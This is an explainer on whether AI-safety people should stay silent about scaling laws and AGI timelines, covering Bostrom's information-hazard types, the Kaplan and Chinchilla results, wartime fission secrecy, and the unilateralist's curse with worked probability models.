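# Information hazard norms for discussing AI scaling and the nearness of AGI

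## What counts as an information hazard in AI, and what is the scaling hypothesis?

Information hazard norms in AI safety are informal rules about which true things people should not say in public because the wrong listeners might act on them. Much of the argument over these norms concerns two claims. The first is that "scaling works", meaning that neural networks, the learning programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, keep getting more able when developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is near. Some people who fear AGI have held that repeating either claim helps the companies racing to build it. Others who share this fear reply that silence did little to slow the companies and left safety researchers and the public badly informed.

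In this debate, a person's "timelines" are their beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and someone with short timelines expects it soon. "Accelerating timelines" means making AGI arrive sooner, not just revising a guess about when it will. "Capabilities research" is work that makes AI systems more able, as opposed to safer.

### Bostrom's definition and types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the definition requires only a risk of harm, publishing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be a hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, as the explainer *What are information hazards?* points out. The explainer also advises against calling a whole field, such as biology, an information hazard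 without a specific reason for worry.

The information also has to be true. A mistaken announcement that AGI is two years away might attract as much investment as a correct one, but Bostrom left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. Someone who thinks AGI is distant will therefore not regard "AGI is near" as an information hazard, though they may well object to it as hype.

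Bostrom sorted hazards partly by how the information travels. Four of his types matter for AI:

- Data hazard: the danger lies in specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen. In AI, leaked code that trains networks faster would qualify.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is dangerous even without the details. An AI example is the thought that one plain network design will do, provided someone makes it big enough.
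- Attention hazard: someone points to a powerful possibility that is already public. An AI laboratory might let slip that it has taken an interest in a training technique from an old paper.
- Signalling hazard: an action reveals something about whoever takes it. If a cautious laboratory stakes its budget on one enormous training run, rivals can infer that it is confident of the result.

Attention hazards cause the most trouble in practice, because people can easily mistake public availability for a complete defence. Bostrom thought that drawing attention to public information could still do harm, because an adversary with countless options has to search among them, and anyone who points out the good ones shortens the search. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention, since a person who notices that a secret exists may conclude that it is worth having. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*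 (2022), which sets out the AI safety company's secrecy rules, applies the idea broadly. Its examples of presumptive hazards include code, techniques and theories that make training faster, and even revealing to outsiders that the company is interested in a publicly known technique.

Signalling can also be a reason to discuss a topic openly. Bostrom gives the example of serious academics who avoid an important subject because it attracts cranks, so the most capable people don't work on it. Talk of AGI long carried that stigma, and a norm against discussing it would tend to preserve the stigma.

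Bostrom also classified information hazards by their effects. The relevant type here is the development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new powers that can lead to harm no matter who holds them. His separate "artificial intelligence hazard" covers threats from a program's own intelligence, while knowledge of how to build such a program falls under development hazards. He also distinguished development hazards from competitive hazards, in which a rival gains at one's own expense. A researcher who keeps quiet because they think AGI would be dangerous in anyone's hands is worried about a development hazard, while a company that hides its training method from another company may just be protecting its lead. An outsider often cannot tell which motive is behind the secrecy.

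People shortened the term to "infohazard" and gave it a second meaning. Conjecture noted that some use it for information that directly harms the person who hears it, and others for information that makes collective destruction more likely as it spreads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (2022) that the first usage had given the word mystical overtones that didn't fit the second. He considered "sociohazard" and a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", before settling on "exfohazard". Thane Ruthenis, in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023), names insights into AI capabilities as the chief example. The newer word fits scaling well, because learning that bigger networks perform better doesn't harm the learner, and any harm would come from many people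 acting on it. Many writers nevertheless kept using "infohazard".

### The scaling hypothesis and scaling laws

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks keep gaining general abilities as researchers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, gives a strong form in which researchers who have found a design that scales need only train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone building it in. In a weaker form, size matters, but researchers must still invent the right components one at a time.

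A scaling law is something much narrower. It is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its computing power. The best-known set came from a team at OpenAI: Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it does so, and falls as the model assigns higher probability to the word that actually comes next. When the team spent its computing power in the most efficient way, the loss L followed the compute C like this:

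L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

The regularity of these returns made them interesting, even though they look poor. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. A laboratory could thus estimate what a large training run would gain before paying for it, and could expect to gain more from enlarging a network than from improving its shape.

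None of this establishes the scaling hypothesis, because loss is not the same thing as ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would carry over to useful tasks. They also warned that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. Branwen compares a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random with one that always gets the pronoun right. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. So a person could accept every number in the 2020 paper and still doubt that bigger models would one day reason or run a business.

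*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental settings. The OpenAI team expected its own trend to fail at some point, because text is never perfectly predictable and so the loss cannot fall to zero. The team's equations began to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, though it thought this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

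Part of the recipe also soon needed correction. The 2020 results implied that a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study of more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which for ten times the compute means a little over three times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the OpenAI team's use of one fixed schedule for how fast its models learn, whatever the length of training. This made training on less data look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to the training length.

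As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. The finding did not undermine the broad claim about scale, but it changed how developers should divide compute between model size and training data.

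### Four things a person might disclose

"Talking about scaling" covers at least four different acts, though people often argue about it as if it were one. An argument that succeeds against one of them may fail against another.

The statement that scaling works looks like the mildest potential hazard. A listener with money can act on it by buying more chips, without knowing much else. But the supporting formulas have been public since January 2020, so repeating the claim since then has created at most what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, unless the speaker has private results that give the claim extra weight.

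The claim that AGI is near is about timing, and it does not follow from the scaling hypothesis. Even if scaling works, developers might run out of text, chips or money well before reaching AGI. The date also depends on the definition of AGI. Some writers require that it learn from as few examples as a person needs, which may push the date back. Builders can learn from a forecast how much they stand to gain, but not how to build AGI. Everyone else, including governments and people choosing a career in safety research, can learn how long they have to prepare.

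An unknown person who asserts either statement on a forum will convince few people, but reasons that others can check, such as a graph, may convince a research director. Reasons also let sceptics find mistakes, so a field that withholds them loses its means of correcting itself. But they tend to reveal much of the method too. OpenAI's 2020 curves, for example, were both evidence for scaling and a guide to doing it.

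The last category is technical method, such as code, training schedules, or the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, treated method and publicity as separate matters. In *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* (2023), he praised DeepMind for what he took to be a deliberate retreat from hype about AGI, but regretted that it had published Chinchilla.

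### The case for silence

Put as an argument, the case for keeping quiet has five premises:

1. The statement is true.
2. The people who could act on it do not yet believe it.
3. Believing it would change what they do, and so speed up progress towards AGI.
4. Faster progress is harmful.
5. Silence costs less than the harm it prevents.

The conclusion that one should not make the statement depends on all five premises, and people dispute every one of them. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true. Being confident in the conclusion therefore requires being very confident in each premise. This does not refute the argument, because a one-in-three chance of helping to cause a catastrophe is serious.

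Researchers still disagreed in 2020 about whether the scaling hypothesis was true, and many thought large networks would soon stop improving. Advocates of silence are also in an awkward position, because staying silent on the grounds that scaling works requires being fairly sure that it does, while giving up the public argument that might have exposed an error.

The premise that AI builders do not yet believe the scaling hypothesis depends heavily on which builders one asks, and when. Aird's *Information hazards* (2020) proposed a quick check on whether a possible hazard deserves any thought, based on the information's "potency" (roughly, how much it could do) and its "counterfactual rarity" (roughly, how few people would have it anyway). Branwen argued in 2020 that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did, which would have made the belief rare among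 the people who mattered most. It is no longer rare among them. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on systems that speed up their own development. A forum post could not reveal the importance of AGI to people who already talk like this to reporters, although it might still reach an investor or a minister.

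There is some evidence from OpenAI on whether belief changes behaviour. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company hired expert forecasters before releasing GPT-4, and that they predicted quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received would reduce what OpenAI called "acceleration risk". The report adds that quiet publicity can have a limited effect, particularly when a release offers new, easily accessible abilities. These forecasts concerned a famous company's product launch, so they modestly support the idea that a laboratory's publicity matters but provide very little evidence about the effect of remarks by outsiders.

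Most people in this debate agree that faster progress is harmful, though not everyone working in AI does. OpenAI worried that racing would lower safety standards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans for the possibility that AI will accelerate its own development, which may leave developers very little calendar time to respond to a new danger. Someone who expects AGI to cure diseases long before it threatens anybody will deny that faster progress is harmful. Even people who accept that it is harmful can make exceptions, since a result that brings AGI sooner may still be worth publishing if it makes a good outcome more likely.

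The premise about the downsides of secrecy is the hardest to settle in general. Bostrom, whose vocabulary the case for silence uses, thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers and these are often greater. He added that secrecy policies have historically tended to serve special interests. Conjecture, despite its strictness, allowed that nearly all research ideas are valuable only if shared. When Soares praised DeepMind's reticence, one reader replied that it made them nervous, because they did not want an extremely capable system to surprise them after a company had quietly decided all its properties. How much weight this worry deserves depends on what the company withholds. The public loses its chance to prepare if a laboratory hides that it expects AGI within a few years, but loses little if the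 laboratory hides a faster training schedule.

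## How could saying that something works speed up research?

The case for silence depends on people acting differently once they believe that scaling works or that AGI is near. That belief can bring AGI sooner only if it leads someone to start a project they otherwise wouldn't have, change fields, spend money, found a company or copy a rival. Each of these depends on conditions that often aren't met.

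### How belief turns into progress

Proof that a goal is reachable removes some of the risk of trying. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it succeeded. A laboratory that cares only about expected profit will start once it puts the chance of success above 20%. If news that a rival's method worked raises its estimate from 10% to 30%, it will start the project. A rise from 30% to 90% wouldn't change that decision, though it might enlarge the budget. The news therefore prompts a new project only if the laboratory trusts the evidence and was held back by real doubts about success, rather than by something else, such as a shortage of chips.

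Saying that something works can draw the attention of people who are already doing research and move that idea to the top of their list. This speeds up AGI only if the people who switch have the right skills and were previously doing something less useful to AGI. If they would have heard the same thing three months later, the remark saved three months at most.

Saying that something works can attract funding if the funder trusts the speaker and has money to spare, but the funding speeds up research only if it can buy what the project lacks. New firms may not speed up research either if ten companies end up sharing the chips and engineers that used to serve five, though they may still scare the established companies into moving faster.

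Finally, observers can infer hidden facts from what a group does or stops saying. To do this well, they need to know how the group normally behaves, rule out innocent explanations for the change, and be able to act on the guess.

Nuclear fission is a good test case for these ideas because physicists argued about secrecy in dated letters and cables, and historians have since worked out who knew what.

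### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and if enough of them go on to split other nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. In January 1939, when news of fission reached New York, nobody knew how many neutrons each split released. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep the work secret. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

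On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In the letter, which survives in their correspondence, he warned that if each fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and then extremely dangerous bombs. He did not yet ask for silence, but told Joliot-Curie to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. He wrote partly because a secretary at Columbia had opened a misdirected telegram that called Joliot-Curie's experiments secret, and he inferred that they concerned fission. The Paris group was working on fission by then, though Weart could not establish what the telegram referred to.

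Weeks passed without a cable. On 16 March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but, at Szilard's urging, had asked their journal to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris and proposed a delay in publication. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support. The French called the plan very reasonable but too late, and soon afterwards cabled that they would publish.

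The French had more reasons for refusing than the one published letter cited in Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official account. In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie told Szilard that other groups were working on the question and that the press had already explained what fission might do. He accepted an agreement in principle, but thought it would succeed only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the work. Weart adds that the team feared losing priority, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They had also read an American news report that wrongly credited a group in Washington with their discovery.

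Some of this rested on the mistaken French belief that scientists everywhere were running similar neutron experiments. Weart found only one other group doing so, at Columbia. The familiar defence that everyone will know soon anyway was therefore weaker than the French thought. Szilard's plan also had a weakness, since the French knew of only two people behind it, both refugees and neither a senior figure at Columbia.

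### What the French measurement set off

On 7 April the Paris team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which the journal published on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Columbia's estimate of about two had made one look barely possible.

Weart credits this note with setting off official programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and start experimenting with uranium. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The dates fit Weart's account, but the note was probably not the only cause. Joos wrote after a talk by his assistant, Wilhelm Hanle, and the two men were already proposing a "uranium machine". Walker, a historian of the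 German project, traces the international race to the discovery of fission months earlier. The French number encouraged people who were already pursuing the idea, and nobody can say with confidence how much time it saved them.

Harteck later said he wrote to the War Office because there was little support for research in those days. Scientists who want funds have a motive to tell governments that something works, whether or not a rival has published it. The first German project soon stalled because the army drafted many of its physicists. The education ministry had been convinced in April, but it could not protect its own staff from the draft. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that the Army Ordnance Office took over on 1 September 1939 and used its authority to get physicists released from military service.

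Publication also directly helped the two leading groups, in Paris and at Columbia. In an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II*, Kowarski described their exchange as "collaboration by publication", with each group using the other's results until war broke out. This is the most straightforward case of disclosure speeding up research, and it didn't require anyone to change their beliefs.

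Published research persuaded Soviet scientists long before it persuaded the state. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in its account of the historian David Holloway's work, Soviet researchers learned from a *New York Times* article in 1940 how far the American and German programmes had advanced. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged military work on atomic energy, relying mostly on research published abroad. Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded that June.

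### The withheld graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low figure. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side and the number stayed secret.

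Withholding the American figure for carbon's neutron absorption looks like the great success of scientific secrecy. German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and committed themselves to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, re-examined the German reports and reached a different view of why Germany gave up on graphite. Physicists express neutron absorption as a "cross section", here in millibarns, and a lower value is better for a moderator. In 1939 Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3 for carbon, the same value that Anderson and Fermi obtained. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested the best graphite Siemens could supply and calculated 7.5 for its carbon, give or take 1. A colleague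 had estimated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe attributed the absorption to the carbon, but much of it came from traces of boron, which Hanle detected a few months later.

The American number might have led the Germans to suspect impurities sooner, but it would not have given them cleaner graphite. By February 1942 the German Army had acknowledged the boron in a review and still judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Fermi's team succeeded because it found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and because the American government then gave graphite the highest wartime priority. Germany, meanwhile, was short of coke even for making steel.

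So the secrecy probably hindered Germany less than Weart supposed. It may have mattered more elsewhere, since British and Soviet physicists also neglected carbon at first. Park and colleagues deal only with the German and American work.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began persuading American journals to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject. This kept important results within the United States, but it also left a gap in the journals where fission papers would have appeared.

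In 1942, according to the Linda Hall Library, a young Soviet physicist named Georgy Flyorov searched the journals and found nothing on fission from England, the United States or Germany for two years. He concluded that secret bomb projects were under way and wrote to Stalin. His inference was good because physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the first year after its discovery, so he knew what normal activity looked like, and it was hard to believe that every leading laboratory had lost interest at once.

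It is doubtful that Flyorov's letter launched the Soviet bomb project, as popular versions of this story claim. He wrote it in April 1942, but a Soviet spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Soviet intelligence also obtained a copy of the British government's secret report. The New York Review of Books, discussing Holloway's research, leaves open whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Stalin authorised new research in September 1942, and an archivist's note to a wartime letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, credits both the scientists and the spies.

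Those intelligence reports are the best evidence that news of someone else's effort can start a programme. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the Soviets assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, until spies reported how much Britain and America were investing. Nobody had yet shown that a bomb would work, but Moscow was impressed that serious rivals were paying for one.

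Even so, the programme stayed small. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin decided in August 1945, after Hiroshima, to make it a high-priority industrial effort. Kurchatov had understood American progress well before then, so ignorance among the scientists does not explain the delay. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and that a rival had it, but the end of the war was also freeing resources, so it is hard to tell how much each of these contributed to the decision. The episode does suggest that it matters a great deal who comes to believe something, because Kurchatov lacked Stalin's power to commandeer factories.

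### The Soviet copy of the Space Shuttle

In a 2019 forum debate about AGI timelines, one participant used the Space Shuttle to argue that people can infer technical facts from a strategy. The United States said the Shuttle would save money. Soviet planners saw that the figures did not support this, assumed the Americans were rational, and inferred that the Shuttle had a secret use. They built their own shuttle to be ready when the secret came out. The participant thought that if the secret had been real, the Soviets might have worked it out just by asking themselves what the Americans knew. By the same logic, an AI safety group that suddenly reorganised around a short deadline would reveal something to observers even if it never gave its reasons.

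The history supports much of this. In an interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the main Soviet space research institute, recalled that America had been launching less than 150 tons a year but planned to launch 1,770 with the Shuttle. America promised that the Shuttle would cut costs tenfold, but his institute calculated that it would save nothing. His researchers decided that the Shuttle must be for testing laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit.

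A second Soviet institute suggested something more alarming, that the Shuttle could make a surprise dive and drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* shows how the institute's two mathematicians went wrong. They relied on a mistranslation that described the American military as the Shuttle's main future user rather than an important one. They also ignored the fact that the cargo doors were on top of the craft and could not open during re-entry.

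Many accounts say that this bombing study led to Buran, the Soviet shuttle, but the earliest known version of the study dates from 26 February 1976, nine days after the Soviet leadership approved Buran. The approval decree was meant to counter an adversary's military use of space, so the broader suspicion was real. How much Mozzhorin's calculations contributed is uncertain, because nobody has established exactly when his institute made them.

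The Shuttle had no secret purpose. The Pentagon did plan to use it, but the Shuttle's promoters had fooled themselves about the cost. Soviet planners had noticed a real anomaly but had not ruled out this ordinary explanation. Their own shuttle, Buran, made one short uncrewed flight in 1988, and the programme ended in 1992. Observers who infer a hidden discovery from a rival's behaviour may speed up their own work, but they may also spend years and a fortune pursuing something that doesn't exist.

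### Do warnings advertise power?

Some people in the AI debate think warnings carry the same hazard as boasts, because saying that AGI is dangerous implies that it would be powerful, which suggests that somebody could obtain that power. A detailed warning may suggest more, because someone who argues that AGI would kill people by default has to argue that undiscovered algorithms could bring large jumps in ability across many fields, and that nobody would be able to control the resulting systems' goals. An ambitious researcher might take the part about algorithms as a plan and ignore the part about goals. The researcher would have learned no technical method, but might stop tuning programs for better test scores and start looking for general intelligence.

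A warning about AGI might give a general or an investor the idea of building it, but not staff at the leading laboratories, who already want to.

Szilard's own conduct supports the worry. His letter to Joliot-Curie, which he called a precaution, explained how fission might lead to a bomb. Later in 1939, fearing a German weapon, he wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed encouraging America to begin work on one (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). Szilard had campaigned hardest for silence, yet he helped to start the Manhattan Project. Critics similarly charge that AI safety advocates helped to start the leading AI laboratories. But the Einstein letter was slow to take effect, and the committee that Roosevelt's government set up in response was still doing very little in April 1940.

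Whether a warning speeds up research depends on which parts of it the listener believes. The laboratory in the earlier example has a 30% chance of earning $50 million, so its expected return is $15 million on a cost of $10 million. If a warning convinces the laboratory that success would also do it $20 million of damage, the expected return falls to $9 million, which is less than the project costs. If the laboratory believes the technology is powerful but dismisses the damage, or expects other people to suffer it, the warning encourages it to pursue the project.

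The bomb was an especially bad case because a government at war would want it precisely for its destructiveness. An AGI that escapes its owner's control is much less attractive to the owner. So the warning that "a rival may get AGI first and dominate us" seems more likely to start a race than the warning that "nobody yet knows how to control AGI", even though both imply that AGI would be powerful.

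### How scaling differs from fission

Early fission research depended on a few measurements, such as the number of neutrons per fission and how many of them carbon absorbs. They mattered so much because a chain reaction sustains itself only above a certain threshold. A physicist could put such a number in a short letter, and any competent reader could use it. Scaling has no known threshold of this kind. A model's error falls gradually, and anyone who wants a further improvement has to pay for a training run.

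Fission also needed heavy industry, as the graphite story shows, but physicists could settle several basic questions with small teams and modest equipment. Large-scale AI needs large numbers of chips and engineers who can keep them working together for weeks. Telling a poor laboratory that scaling works gives it neither, which weakens the comparison between a forum post about scaling and the French paper of April 1939.

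On funding, though, the comparison with fission may understate the danger. A minister who believed in fission in 1939 had no idea what a given sum would achieve. A scaling law provides an estimate of how much a model will improve with more spending, so a rich believer can set a budget for a better one. The believer can also buy chips and hire engineers, whereas Fermi's team needed a government order to get enough pure graphite. When chips are scarce, some of the new money will only bid up prices or move chips from one company to another. Over several years, it can also pay for new factories.

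Secrecy would also be harder to organise now. In 1939 nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, and by the summer of 1940 the war had convinced most physicists that censorship was reasonable. No single editor handles AI companies' research in this way, and the companies sell what they build, so a rival can buy access to a larger model and test whether it works better.

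## Who should decide when people disagree about the danger?

Without a central editor or committee, an AI researcher who suspects a result is dangerous usually decides alone whether to publish it, and so does everyone else who knows the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too much being published, even when everyone involved is sensible and means well.

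### The unilateralist's curse

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" first describes a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing might help people develop defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. The majority's caution doesn't prevent this, because any one member can release the information.

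In the model, N people each consider an action that any of them could take alone. The action has some true value to the common good, which nobody knows. Each person estimates that value with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that somebody acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

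Suppose that disclosing a certain result is truly worth −1, in arbitrary units, and that eleven people know the result. Each estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A person will favour disclosure only if their error is greater than +1, so a result known to one person would come out about 16% of the time. If any one of the eleven can disclose the result alone, it comes out about 85% of the time. If they vote, a majority approves disclosure only about 0.4% of the time, because at least six people would have to make an error that large.

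In this example, the highest of the eleven estimates determines the outcome, and it is usually too high, even though nobody is selfish or biased and the average estimate is about right. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's worth wins it and overpays. Real disputes also involve worse motives, such as the Joliot-Curie team's fear of losing priority.

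A small case of this kind arose in AI in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, as a security measure. Connor Leahy trained his own copy but decided against releasing it after other people argued with him. In *Addendum*, a note to that decision, he reported that his copy was much weaker than the original. He still held it back, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the weights of their own copy online so that others could build on it. Leahy's decision could not keep a copy of GPT-2 from the public when another group disagreed with him. This is an example of the curse only if the release did more harm than good, which is doubtful, since a model of that size now seems to pose little danger.

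### The proposed remedies

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They describe several ways to achieve this.

The obvious solution is to talk. If the eleven people pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would approve the harmful disclosure only about once in 2,000 cases. But they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. With information hazards, telling the others may also be the very disclosure in dispute.

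People can also discount their own estimates without talking to anyone. A person's decision to disclose matters only if everyone else has decided against it, which is evidence that the person is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires when the true values of possible disclosures are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on an estimate above 1. Extending the calculation to eleven people gives a threshold of about 1.56. The disclosure worth −1 would then happen about 6% of the time instead of 85%, while one worth +1 would still happen about 98% of the time. But each person has to know roughly how many others could act and trust them to follow the same rule, and Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could usually manage this.

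The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines this remedy using a model in which each person has only a good or a bad impression of a paper. Suppose there are fifteen people, and each impression is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a good impression publishes, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. A more thoughtful person notices that their choice matters only if the other fourteen have stayed silent, infers that all fourteen had bad impressions, and stays silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, silence no longer reveals anyone's impression, and each person must again rely on their own.

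The loop ends when each person with a good impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper is then still published about 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in about 2% of cases. Private reasoning does worse here than in the eleven-person example partly because an impression is only good or bad, so nobody can require an unusually favourable one before publishing.

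According to the post, firms bidding in federal auctions adjust well for the winner's curse. They have money at stake and can learn from earlier auctions. But a researcher may only once have to decide whether to disclose something dangerous, and may never find out whether the decision was right.

The last remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the risk in the eleven-person example from 85% to 16%. A more sensible rule is to defer to an existing institution or hold a majority vote. If people cannot communicate, each can imagine a vote and act only if they expect to win it. One precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next February produced guidelines.

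A vote also requires deciding who can take part. Limiting it to people who could make the disclosure is simple, but it may bias the result, because those who thought an ability dangerous may never have acquired it. In AI, somebody who fears larger models is less likely to have learned how to train them, so a vote among people who know the best training methods would probably favor openness. Letting outsiders vote creates a different problem, because they cannot judge a secret without hearing it, and telling them would already disclose it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, discusses this problem in a note and suggests that insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret.

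### When anyone can veto

Now suppose that the true value of disclosure is +1 and that any of the eleven people can prevent it. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one will block it is about 85%, the same as the chance that harmful information would be released in the previous case.

Bostrom and his co-authors say the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action, as with the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applied the point to censorship. If any member of a panel of pre-readers can block a forum post, one who does so against the others' judgement acts as unilaterally as an author who publishes over everyone's objections. A reader of Davis's post pointed out that the panel can avoid this problem by voting.

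The table gives the chance that a disclosure comes out under each rule, with eleven people and independent errors.

| Rule | Harmful disclosure (−1) | Useful disclosure (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may disclose | 85% | nearly 100% |
| Anyone may disclose, but only on an estimate above 1.56 | 6% | 98% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Anyone may veto | nearly 0% | 15% |

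Compared with a vote, a veto removes a very small risk of harm but blocks most useful disclosures. If harmful and useful disclosures were equally common, the veto would be better only if releasing a harmful one were more than 200 times as bad as withholding a useful one. Someone who thinks a disclosure could contribute to human extinction may well accept that ratio.

### Errors that people share

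These figures assume that people err independently, which is unrealistic for AI safety researchers, many of whom read the same essays and one another's forum posts. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a source that all eleven share, the chance that someone makes the harmful disclosure falls from 85% to about 56%, because their judgments differ less. But the chance that a majority wrongly approves it rises from 0.4% to about 9%. If the eleven shared all their errors, they would all make the same decision, and the risk would be 16% with or without a vote.

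A reader commenting on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* made the same point with a hypothetical example. If 90% of a population take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is little more evidence than the guru's opinion alone. If the remaining 10% follow many different gurus and still agree with each other, their view may be better evidence. The reader advised people to form their own opinions but coordinate with others when they act.

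That is hard to do when the norm restricts discussion itself. If people aren't allowed to publish their arguments about scaling, others can only copy the conclusions of someone they trust, which makes them more likely to share the same errors.

### Is it usually bad to act alone?

That forum post's main argument is that unilateral action has mostly done good, and that people already face heavy pressure to conform, from lost funding to prison. One of its examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and his co-authors had already raised this case, since most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them.

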